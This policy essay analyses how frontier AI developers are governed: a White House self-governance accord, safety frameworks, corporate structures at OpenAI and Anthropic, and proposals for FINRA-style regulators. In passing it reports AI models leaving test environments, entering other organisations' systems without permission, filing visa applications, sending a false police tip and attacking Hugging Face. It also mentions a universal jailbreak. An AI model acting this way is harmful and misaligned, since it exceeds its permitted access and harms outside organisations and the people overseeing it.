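Evidence from this autumn suggests that investors, at least, are forgiving. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models accessed systems they should not have. Yet Basu describes reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's draft prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Both valuations might have been higher without the incidents, but the incidents did not stop either company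 from trying to raise money on an enormous scale.

Trump, Sacks, Zuckerberg and Huang defend somewhat different versions of self-governance. Trump expects the companies to police each other, with law enforcement as a backstop: "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that." Two weeks before the accord, he had posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That approach leaves much to one official's discretion and differs from leaving companies alone. Zuckerberg emphasizes procedure more, and told reporters to expect internal risk reviews and external auditors. Huang, in his remark about trust, treats safety as part of selling a good product.

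Sacks said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Basu reads this as a sign that Sacks considered the job done. Amodei, who signed the same document, called it only "a start". The practical disagreement is whether self-governance can be permanent or is a stopgap until legislators know what to require.

Trump's idea that rivals will police each other has some merit. Once a model is on sale, competitors can test it, and they gain customers by exposing its flaws. But they cannot inspect a model that a company is still training or using only internally, and several of this year's incidents happened before release.

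### How a developer decides whether to release a model

A developer that follows current industry practice starts preparing for the hospital decision long before the model is ready. It publishes a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. For cyberattacks, the developer might set a threshold at a model that lets someone with modest skill do what would otherwise take an expert. The company commits to adding specified safeguards if a model crosses the threshold, or to withholding the model until it has them. Writing this down in advance makes it harder for executives to explain away a bad result.

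Every major developer now publishes such a framework, according to Stavros Gadinis in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). Gadinis is a Berkeley law professor who has written a book on how companies govern themselves before laws require it. Since January, he notes, California has required the largest developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, so the frameworks are no longer wholly voluntary.

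During and after training, the developer's testers try to make the model carry out the dangerous tasks described in the framework. For example, they might ask it to break into a copy of a hospital's network. If it succeeds, they know that the capability exists, but a failure is less conclusive because a more skilled attacker might have succeeded with the same model.

The results then go to an internal review board, usually senior people who did not build the product. They can ask for more tests, demand changes, restrict who may use the model, or recommend against release. In the hospital case, they would have a report that the model "might" help an attacker but no reliable estimate of the probability, so they would have to use their judgement to answer the framework's question.

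Many developers also let outsiders test a model before release. Gadinis reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request. The institute published the result. METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month this spring with unreleased models from four developers. Before releasing AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, DeepMind consulted more than thirty experts in fields such as biosecurity and human rights, and their advice affected how it did so.

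The developer publishes a system card when it releases the model, describing the tests, the model's limits and its known failures. Gadinis compares the card to the leaflet in a packet of medicine. The comparison is helpful, but it makes system cards seem more regulated than they are, since American regulators approve the wording of a drug's label and nobody has to approve a system card.

Anthropic provided the best evidence that this process can cost a company money. In April, it decided that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It widened access in July, after the federal government approved. A company that looked only at the next quarter's revenue would be unlikely to do this, although a profit-seeking board could have made the same decision because it feared a disaster under the company's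 name.

A process built around release has a gap, because models can do damage before then. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The models were undergoing the evaluations that should inform a release decision. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the cases itself, but they suggest that developers know their systems less well than the argument for self-governance assumes.

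### Microsoft's internal reviews and the EU's AI Act

The most developed internal structure that Gadinis describes is at Microsoft. A committee of senior executives writes the company's Responsible AI Standard, an Office of Responsible AI enforces it through staff in every engineering team, and a board committee oversees both. Proposals that could do particular harm go to a Sensitive Uses review, which bases its decisions partly on how it handled similar cases and can refer hard cases to the chief executive.

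This review has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including 450 in the past year, about twice the average of the earlier years. The reviewers once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. That refusal is more informative than the total, because a committee can process many cases without changing anything. Judging the review properly requires knowing how often it stopped or altered a project that would have made money, and Gadinis gives only this one example. That case also concerned a customer's use of a product. Deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release is a different kind of question, with far more revenue at stake.

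Gadinis concludes from structures like these that the EU copied the firms' own regime "almost intact" into its AI Act. If he is right, companies were ahead of governments in working out how to control AI, and self-governance deserves much of the credit for the law.

Microsoft's review could have influenced the EU's AI Act, since it was running two years before the European Commission proposed the Act. Frontier developers' safety frameworks came too late to influence the proposal, because Anthropic published the first prominent one in September 2023. But they do seem to have influenced the code of practice for general-purpose models that accompanies the Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that sign it agree to write a safety framework and report on each model, much as the leading companies were already doing.

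The core of the Act, its rules for high-risk systems, comes from European product-safety law, which has for decades required makers of toys, lifts and medical devices to assess their products against legal requirements, document the result and attach a CE mark. Where the Act resembles Microsoft's procedures, both may derive from older ways of managing risk. The Act also bans some uses of AI outright and allows heavy fines, and no company had adopted similar measures for itself.

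So "copied" is too strong for the Act as a whole, though it reasonably describes parts of the later code. Companies can be a good source of rules without being good at enforcing them against themselves, and Gadinis does not think they are good at enforcement. He complains, "Nobody independent checks that the process happened," and wants an independent board to write standards for auditors to apply.

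### What the White House accord commits companies to

The accord is a page of text and a page of signatures. Trump signed it with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. It covers their six companies but not Microsoft, whose internal reviews Gadinis most admires, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch that day.

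webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives much of the wording. The signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and they commit themselves to four layers of control. They also agree to meet regularly to update safety standards, and they accept that it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time". They set no dates in September. The dates in the table come from a meeting with government officials on 3 December.

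| Layer | What each company agreed to in September | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and keep them from entering other systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
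| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The design is sensible, and banks organise their risk controls in a similar way. Engineers make mistakes, so a separate team checks their work. That team may be too close to the engineers, so an outsider checks it as well. Since executives might ignore the findings, the reports go to directors who do not work for the company. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

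Trump calls the accord "morally binding," but it is a promise without legal force. Mascellino points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that never hired an auditor would embarrass itself and annoy the president without breaking any law. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that deceive consumers, as it has done over broken privacy promises. A company would therefore be taking a legal risk if it advertised an audit it had never commissioned, though it would probably be safe if it skipped the audit and said nothing.

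The accord has no published standard for judging whether a company's controls are good enough, no penalty for failing, and no provision giving anyone outside the company the power to stop a release. If an auditor found that the hospital model's safeguards did not work, they would report this to the board committee, which should then make sure the company fixed them. The four layers do not require the company to keep the model off the market in the meantime or to tell the public what the auditor found.

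Government testing does not fill these gaps. In June, Trump signed an order that lets security agencies examine the models with the strongest hacking abilities before launch. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that companies take part voluntarily and that the agencies cannot block a launch. The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

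### What has happened under the accord

Trump moved quickly to name an overseer, choosing Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on 4 October to lead a task force that he called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

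*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had by then taken its first action, after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Anthropic also disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The task force told developers that they must report security incidents and remedy any harm, a process it said "is not optional". *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls this a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after Trump had endorsed a voluntary system. The task force's response suggests that even an administration committed to self-policing stops trusting it when a model interferes with the government's own work.

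The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the dates in the table. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, stresses that the pledges remain voluntary. The wording on board committees is especially weak. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by the end of January.

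In early December, the accord had an overseer and a timetable but few visible results. None of the six companies had publicly named an auditor hired under it. Some already had board committees that dealt with safety, including one OpenAI set up in 2024, but these were not results of the accord. Nine weeks is a short time to choose an auditor for work that hardly existed a few years ago. Still, supporters of self-governance argue that companies can act in weeks when governments need years, and these companies would not commit to a date until after a government meeting.

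### Can a company be judge in its own cause?

A long legal tradition holds that nobody should judge a case in which they have a stake. James Madison explained in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787) that self-interest biases a person's judgement and may well corrupt their integrity. Bias alone is enough to support the objection to self-governance. In the hospital example, the right decision depends on a probability that no known method can measure reliably. Honest people whose careers and shares depend on the release will tend to estimate it as low. They also chose the threshold, ran the tests and will decide whether they kept to their own rules.

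Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it is crucial for the leading developers' intentions to match the public interest, and he doubted that self-policing deserves so much faith. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

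Defenders of the accord can answer that its third layer is meant to address this problem. An outside auditor gains nothing from the release. With access to the logs, the auditor could discover that testers had skipped an evaluation or that managers had rewritten an awkward conclusion. Even the prospect of an audit should make people keep better records and follow their own rules more closely. If the auditor is competent and free to speak, the company is no longer the only judge of whether it kept its promises.

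How much this achieves depends on what the auditor has to check. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. The audit therefore addresses bias in how the company applies its rules, but not in how it chooses them. Suppose the developer's framework requires it to withhold only models that can shut down a hospital network without human help, and the tests show that this model needs a person to guide it, though not a skilled one. The auditor confirms that the testers followed every step correctly, and the company puts the model on sale.

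The accord is also vague about the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An evaluator might review controls it helped to design. It might also accept a narrow assignment that leaves out the main dangers, and customers might then mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would presumably gain from stricter rules.

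Companies could close many of these gaps without a law. Desai proposes that assessors disclose their commercial relationships, work to defined criteria and submit to independent quality review, and the six signatories could write these terms into their contracts this month. The companies would still choose and pay their assessors, which is the weakness Karpf saw in Anthropic's voluntary evaluators. Assessors have a reason to soften their reports if they expect harsh findings to lose them the next contract.

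Even an auditor who is willing to report bad news depends on the board committee to act on it. At Meta and SpaceX, Zuckerberg and Musk have enough votes to choose the directors who would sit on that committee. These directors may have no other ties to the company and may take the work seriously. But if an auditor told them that a model was too dangerous to release and the founder disagreed, blocking the release would mean overruling the person who can replace them.

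## Changing the company itself: benefit corporations, trusts and public shareholdings

A director who blocks a release at Meta can lose their seat, because Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the board. Some people conclude that the remedy is to change who owns and controls a company, so that its directors don't want to make a dangerous release. They prefer this to relying on a law to stop directors who do.

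Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains the company's structure, similarly argues that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form does not make directors directly accountable to other stakeholders or align their incentives with the public's interests. The company wanted directors who would strike the right balance at "key junctures", when a decision would have effects far beyond Anthropic. Releasing the model that might help someone shut down a hospital network would be one such juncture.

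Control from inside the company has advantages over regulation. Directors can see test results that no agency has requested, and they can act on them the same day. Their authority also covers models the company uses only internally. A charter stays in force when an election changes government policy, and it is legally binding, unlike the White House accord. It is difficult, however, to find directors who will use their power against the company's financial interests, and to ensure that they keep that power.

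### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). That stake would not normally be enough to choose the whole board, but the foundation also holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove any of them.

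The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring, and both attached conditions before letting it proceed. California supervises charitable assets held in the state. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The two states' conditions largely match. California's are in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025), which OpenAI signed.

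The most unusual condition requires the directors of the business to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, and not stockholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. When deciding whether the hospital model is safe, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $2 billion it could earn, which directors of an ordinary PBC would have to weigh.

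A contract with the business also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety. The committee can require changes or halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, a power that an auditor hired under the White House accord lacks.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, is not allowed to be a director of the business, but he can attend all its board meetings as an observer and receives everything its directors receive.

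There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups, quotes the testimony and finds it encouraging, but points out that outsiders don't know when or why the committee acted. Kolter's description would fit anything from a three-day delay over missing paperwork to a three-month delay over a dangerous capability.

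The obvious weakness is that the foundation and the business share most of their directors. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the board of the business. Delaware had required at least two such directors within a year, and OpenAI apparently met the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also joined the committee. His appointment suggests that OpenAI was not looking for a docile overseer, since Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, states that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

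However, two people cannot outvote the rest of a board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors in common, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two directors who joined both boards in July also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. California's remedy is annual training for anyone on both boards, and the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide it. This training seems unlikely to change a vote worth billions of dollars.

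The foundation's wealth creates a less obvious conflict. Not For Private Gain values the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If the hospital model would earn $2 billion, the foundation's 26% share would be $520 million, about half of the $1 billion it said in March it would spend, at a minimum, over the following year. Directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' finances when they decide on safety. But a director who regards the foundation's grants for medical research as part of the mission could consider the money anyway and sincerely believe they were following the rule.

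The committee also seems short of help. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to support their oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That description omits the nonprofit's power to stop a release.

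The foundation's control has no expiry date, but its board may give up its special shares. It must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or an amendment that materially weakens those shares. Delaware must receive advance notice of any significant change in governance. Neither state has an explicit veto, though three weeks is long enough for an attorney general to go to court. The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it.

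A stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner, will test these terms. With a limited exception, the company needs the foundation's written approval to issue new stock that gives holders a vote on directors. So outside investors probably cannot take control of the company's board unless the foundation lets them. The foundation's board, most of whose members are also directors of the company, would make that decision.

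### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divided control among several groups before it listed its shares in November 2026. Investors could read the terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The table lists the five classes of stock as described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Lichtenberg and Popular AI, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
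|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees | Only on certain protections | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on almost everything, including the election of three directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
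| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The trust has five seats, and in October the trustees had filled four. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees choose their own successors and have no financial stake in the company. This arrangement creates less conflict of interest than OpenAI's, since the trust would lose no money by blocking the hospital model.

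Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is less impressed, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. In a dispute over test results, trustees who cannot judge the evidence will have to decide whose account to believe. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that any such arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees.

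The trust has less direct power than many people assume. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says it can stop company decisions. But as Popular AI points out, the prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they can replace directors until a majority of the board agrees with them.

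That power is limited for one of the trust's four seats, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. If the trust nominates someone for this seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Employees may well care more about safety than outside investors do, but many of them also own stock.

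The trust's share has no end date, though it is unclear how hard it would be to abolish. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), explains that under the charter in force before the listing, turning that share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The blogger suspected that the trust agreement, which was not public in early October, gave some large majority of shareholders another way to dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while employees do not side with them.

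The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. Until then, the founders have 50.1% of the vote regardless of how much of Anthropic they own. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, and together the seven own roughly 10% of the company. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged to, they will own about 2% and have the same voting power. They will then have little to gain personally from a reckless release, but also little to lose from a bad decision.

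Public shareholders can do very little. The prospectus warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" on which stockholders vote. Their votes can decide the outcome only when no majority of the founders agrees, because the founders' votes are then divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. Public shareholders can also sell their shares or, if they hold enough stock, sue under the PBC statute.

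Investors bought the shares anyway, and experience gave them some reason to. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that a developer can take votes away from shareholders without losing access to their money, which the whole approach depends on. It does not prove that founder control improves a company, since founders of the most promising companies can demand control because investors are so eager to buy shares.

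### A disputed release at each company

Suppose the hospital model belongs to OpenAI, the safety staff want to withhold it, and Altman, the chief executive, wants to release it and earn the $2 billion.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule him without having to show that he broke the framework. The board of the business cannot simply outvote the committee, which belongs to the foundation and has its right of approval by contract.

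Altman could argue that the release is not a "safety and security" matter. That argument would be weak for a model that might help someone attack a hospital, and stronger for one that might put people out of work. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security".

He could also appeal to the foundation's board, which could presumably replace the committee's members. The memorandum requires notice to California of any material change to the committee's authority. It does not mention changes to the committee's membership, though it bars directors of the business from serving as chair. Delaware might treat a purge as a significant change in governance and expect notice. The directors would also remember that an earlier board fired Altman in 2023 and he was back within days.

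The committee would know about the planned release, because it reviews models beforehand. It is less certain to know that the safety staff had objected. Kolter receives whatever the company's directors receive, but the directors might not be told about the objection either. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about its earlier containment failures before its models attacked Hugging Face in July.

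The attorneys general might learn of a dispute over a release only after the model is on sale. OpenAI must make senior people from the business available to meet California's office every quarter, and it must supply timely information about its operations. But no condition requires it to report such a dispute, and a model could go on sale between meetings. OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission every year, which is more than Delaware's PBC statute requires but far too infrequent to alert the attorneys general before a release.

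California's attorney general could still demand an explanation. If directors turned out to have taken the $2 billion into account, the attorney general could sue in the San Francisco Superior Court for breach of the memorandum. Delaware's attorney general could act for the foundation's beneficiaries. Because an elected official can question the company and a court can impose a consequence, this part of OpenAI's structure comes close to public accountability in Bovens's sense.

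It is a limited version, though. The foundation has to pay for the experts California hires to review a sale or a change of control, but not for experts to assess a model. To challenge OpenAI's account of a hacking test, a state lawyer would have to rely on whatever technical help the office could find. The hospital could not invoke the memorandum.

Now suppose the model belongs to Anthropic and Dario Amodei wants to release it. The trust exists in case the chief executive is wrong or someone else holds the job, so this case matters even though it may seem unlikely given Amodei's public arguments for restraint.

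The prospectus does not make clear who decides. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for such a question to go to the board. Executives run the company day to day, so the first decision presumably belongs to Amodei or someone who works for him. The board, like any other, can overrule its chief executive. Its directors may consider the hospital's losses, but they must also consider the stockholders' $2 billion.

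If all four directors chosen by the trust opposed the release, they would have a majority of the seven. In October, however, one of their seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Amodei; his sister Daniela, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Before the listing, according to loops, the chief executive broke ties. If the board had split along those lines, Amodei would have settled the dispute over his own decision. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

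The trustees could not order Anthropic to hold the model back. They could fill the empty seat or replace a director they had chosen if that director sided with Amodei, subject to the special rule for one of the seats, but Amodei could release the model while they looked for candidates. The trust's main value is probably that the threat of losing a seat may make directors more careful before an argument begins, and it is much less useful after that.

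It is also unclear whether anyone would have to tell the trustees about the dispute. The structure gives no one outside the company a right to know about it. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has a memorandum with it. A shareholder with enough stock could sue over the balancing duty, but would first have to learn what had happened and then get past the safe harbour that defeated MPower's stockholders. Apart from what other laws require, no outsider could compel Anthropic to explain why it had rejected its safety staff's advice.

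On paper, then, OpenAI is better able to stop a single dangerous release. A named committee can refuse it, and a public official can ask questions afterward. Anthropic's overseers have less reason to want the release, but they can act only by changing the board, so the company's structure should work better over several years than over several weeks.

Neither structure affects what competitors do, so a company that waits alone loses just as much business to its rival when a trust or a foundation has chosen its directors. Anthropic seems to accept this. By Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, the company will invite outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will adopt the rest of Amodei's plan for slowing down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. A board that puts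 the mission first could still approve the hospital model, reasoning that a less careful company would otherwise set the pace.

### Making the public an owner

Other proposals would leave control of the companies unchanged and give the public a share of their value. VandeHei and Allen describe three, which differ mainly in who would hold the shares.

Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a national investment fund. The fund could pay returns directly to Americans, much as Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The plan is preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress. The stake would be worth $70 billion at the valuation of about $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was reportedly seeking this autumn.

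OpenAI has not clarified where the shares would come from. If the company issued new ones, every existing owner's stake would shrink in proportion, and the foundation's would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If the foundation handed over its own shares, its stake would fall to 21% and other investors would give up nothing. Not For Private Gain rightly raises concern about the second option, because the government would receive shares that a charity already held for the benefit of humanity.

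Anthropic put about 847 million shares, or 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund shortly before the listing. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, the fund's shares would be worth $100 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. Including the shares that founders and employees had already promised, about 20% of the company is now meant for the public good. People chosen by the company, or by its founders and staff, will presumably decide what the public good requires.

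Musk urged Anthropic to give shares "directly to the public" instead. In October, he pledged to give every American child one share of SpaceX in 2027. At the share price at the time, this would cost about $10.5 billion, or roughly $150 a child. He called the gift the first of many but did not explain how it would work.

These proposals respond to a serious concern that AI could make a few companies enormously rich while many people lose their jobs. Ownership is one way to spread the gains, and it does not depend on Congress raising taxes every year. A direct gift also avoids the paternalism of a foundation that decides what people need. But the proposals do very little to resolve who should decide on dangerous releases.

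The hospital model shows why. In the version without benefits to users, shareholders expected to gain $1 billion from a release and everyone else expected to lose $4 billion. If the public owned 5% of the company, it would receive $50 million of the gain and still be $3.95 billion worse off. The company would still gain $1 billion in total, so its directors would have the same financial reason to go ahead. Even if the public owned all the shares, it would expect to lose $3 billion unless its representatives could also stop the release.

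The shares would also be little use as insurance, because a disaster on that scale would destroy the company's $100 billion of equity and make the public's stake worthless just when the hospital needed money.

A 5% owner could not win a vote on the release in any case. The shares in Anthropic's fund carry no votes except where the law requires them. At SpaceX, the children could not outvote Musk even if they all agreed. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints every director, so a government with 5% of the ordinary shares could not choose any.

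Government ownership could even weaken regulation. Suppose an agency was considering a rule that would delay OpenAI's next model by six months, and investors expected the delay to cut the company's value by 10%. At a $1.4 trillion valuation, the government's 5% stake would lose $7 billion. The officials writing the rule might not care about the loss, but the treasury secretary would, and so would members of Congress whose voters were expecting a dividend, so the companies would have little need to lobby against the rule themselves.

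The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so a 5% stake would add to its existing interest in AI profits rather than create a new one. But a stake works differently from a tax. A developer that is still losing money pays little tax on profits, while its shares may already be very valuable. Share prices also react within minutes, so everyone could see what a rule had cost the fund. And most taxpayers don't know how much of the budget comes from a particular company, but a household that received an AI dividend would notice when it shrank.

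No government has owned a large enough share of a frontier developer to test this prediction. It could be wrong, because a government has reasons for caution that a private shareholder lacks: it pays for emergency services and answers to voters if their hospitals stop working. Congress could reduce the danger by giving the fund independent managers and barring them from any contact with the regulator. But Congress would still oversee both the fund and the regulator, and its members would hear from the people who received the dividends.

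A government that wanted a say over risk would need something closer to the Class T share that Anthropic's trust holds, which none of the three proposals includes. An example would be a single share that paid no dividends but carried a veto over releases that a public body judged too dangerous.

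## Private regulators supervised by the state

A public body with a veto over dangerous releases would need staff who can judge a model's test results. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, writes that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. A private organisation could pay it. This is a large part of the case for a middle position, in which a private body with technical staff writes and applies the rules while a government agency supervises it.

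Lawyers use the term "self-regulatory organisation" for a private regulator supervised by the state. Congress has used this model to regulate stockbroking, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Companies must join and the rules are legally binding, unlike under self-governance.

### How FINRA regulates brokers

Most of the AI proposals are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member, so a broker who dislikes FINRA's rules cannot leave and stay in business. Members' fees fund most of its work. According to Thomas, its board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry.

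FINRA's staff draft new rules and send them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the financial markets. The SEC can approve, edit or veto them (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). FINRA's examiners then inspect firms for compliance. FINRA may fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and expulsion ends the firm's business with the public. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

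In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court's reason was that the Constitution limits how much power a private body can exercise without government control. Refusing to let a company release a model would resemble an expulsion, because it would take effect at once and could cost the company billions of dollars before any appeal. A private AI regulator might therefore need a government agency to confirm each refusal.

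FINRA regulates brokers under the SEC's supervision, so public control is indirect. The Washington Examiner had argued a year before *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that self-regulatory organisations are opaque, unaccountable private bodies exercising powers that belong in government. In the 2026 article, the newspaper nevertheless says that self-regulation may suit frontier AI, which moves faster than federal rulemaking.

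FINRA's record is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, who said that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted". In the first year it applied the label to nobody, although SLCG, a consultancy that advises on securities litigation, had identified at least 13 firms that seemed to qualify. SLCG may have an interest in finding lax enforcement, but it is still surprising that FINRA did not label a single firm.

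Fines on that scale would not deter the developer in the hospital case. A developer that expected to earn $2 billion from releasing its model would readily pay $10 million. An AI regulator would need the power to stop the release or impose far larger penalties than Bennett described.

### The designs of 2026

This summer the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models and then OpenAI's, case by case. Both companies objected, and several people proposed a more regular system.

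Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) recommends a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Industry would fund it, independent directors and company representatives would share the board, and a federal agency would supervise it. Any company that had developed a frontier model would have to join. Until experts devised a test based on what models can do, a frontier model would be one trained with more than about 10^26 computing operations.

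Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check its compliance. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate testing standards. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as certification rather than a discretionary government power to block the release.

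The companies would have considerable protection. Auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, developers could respond to the findings before a report became final, and the report would go only to the FARO. Keeping the report secret makes sense because a published list of security weaknesses would help attackers. But an auditor who reads only the documents on a standard list is unlikely to discover that the developer left something out of them. Google expects tougher audits once there are common standards to audit against.

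A few weeks later, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, went further in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposing a body that would test the models itself. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Over time the body would write tests that developers had never seen, so that they could not train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

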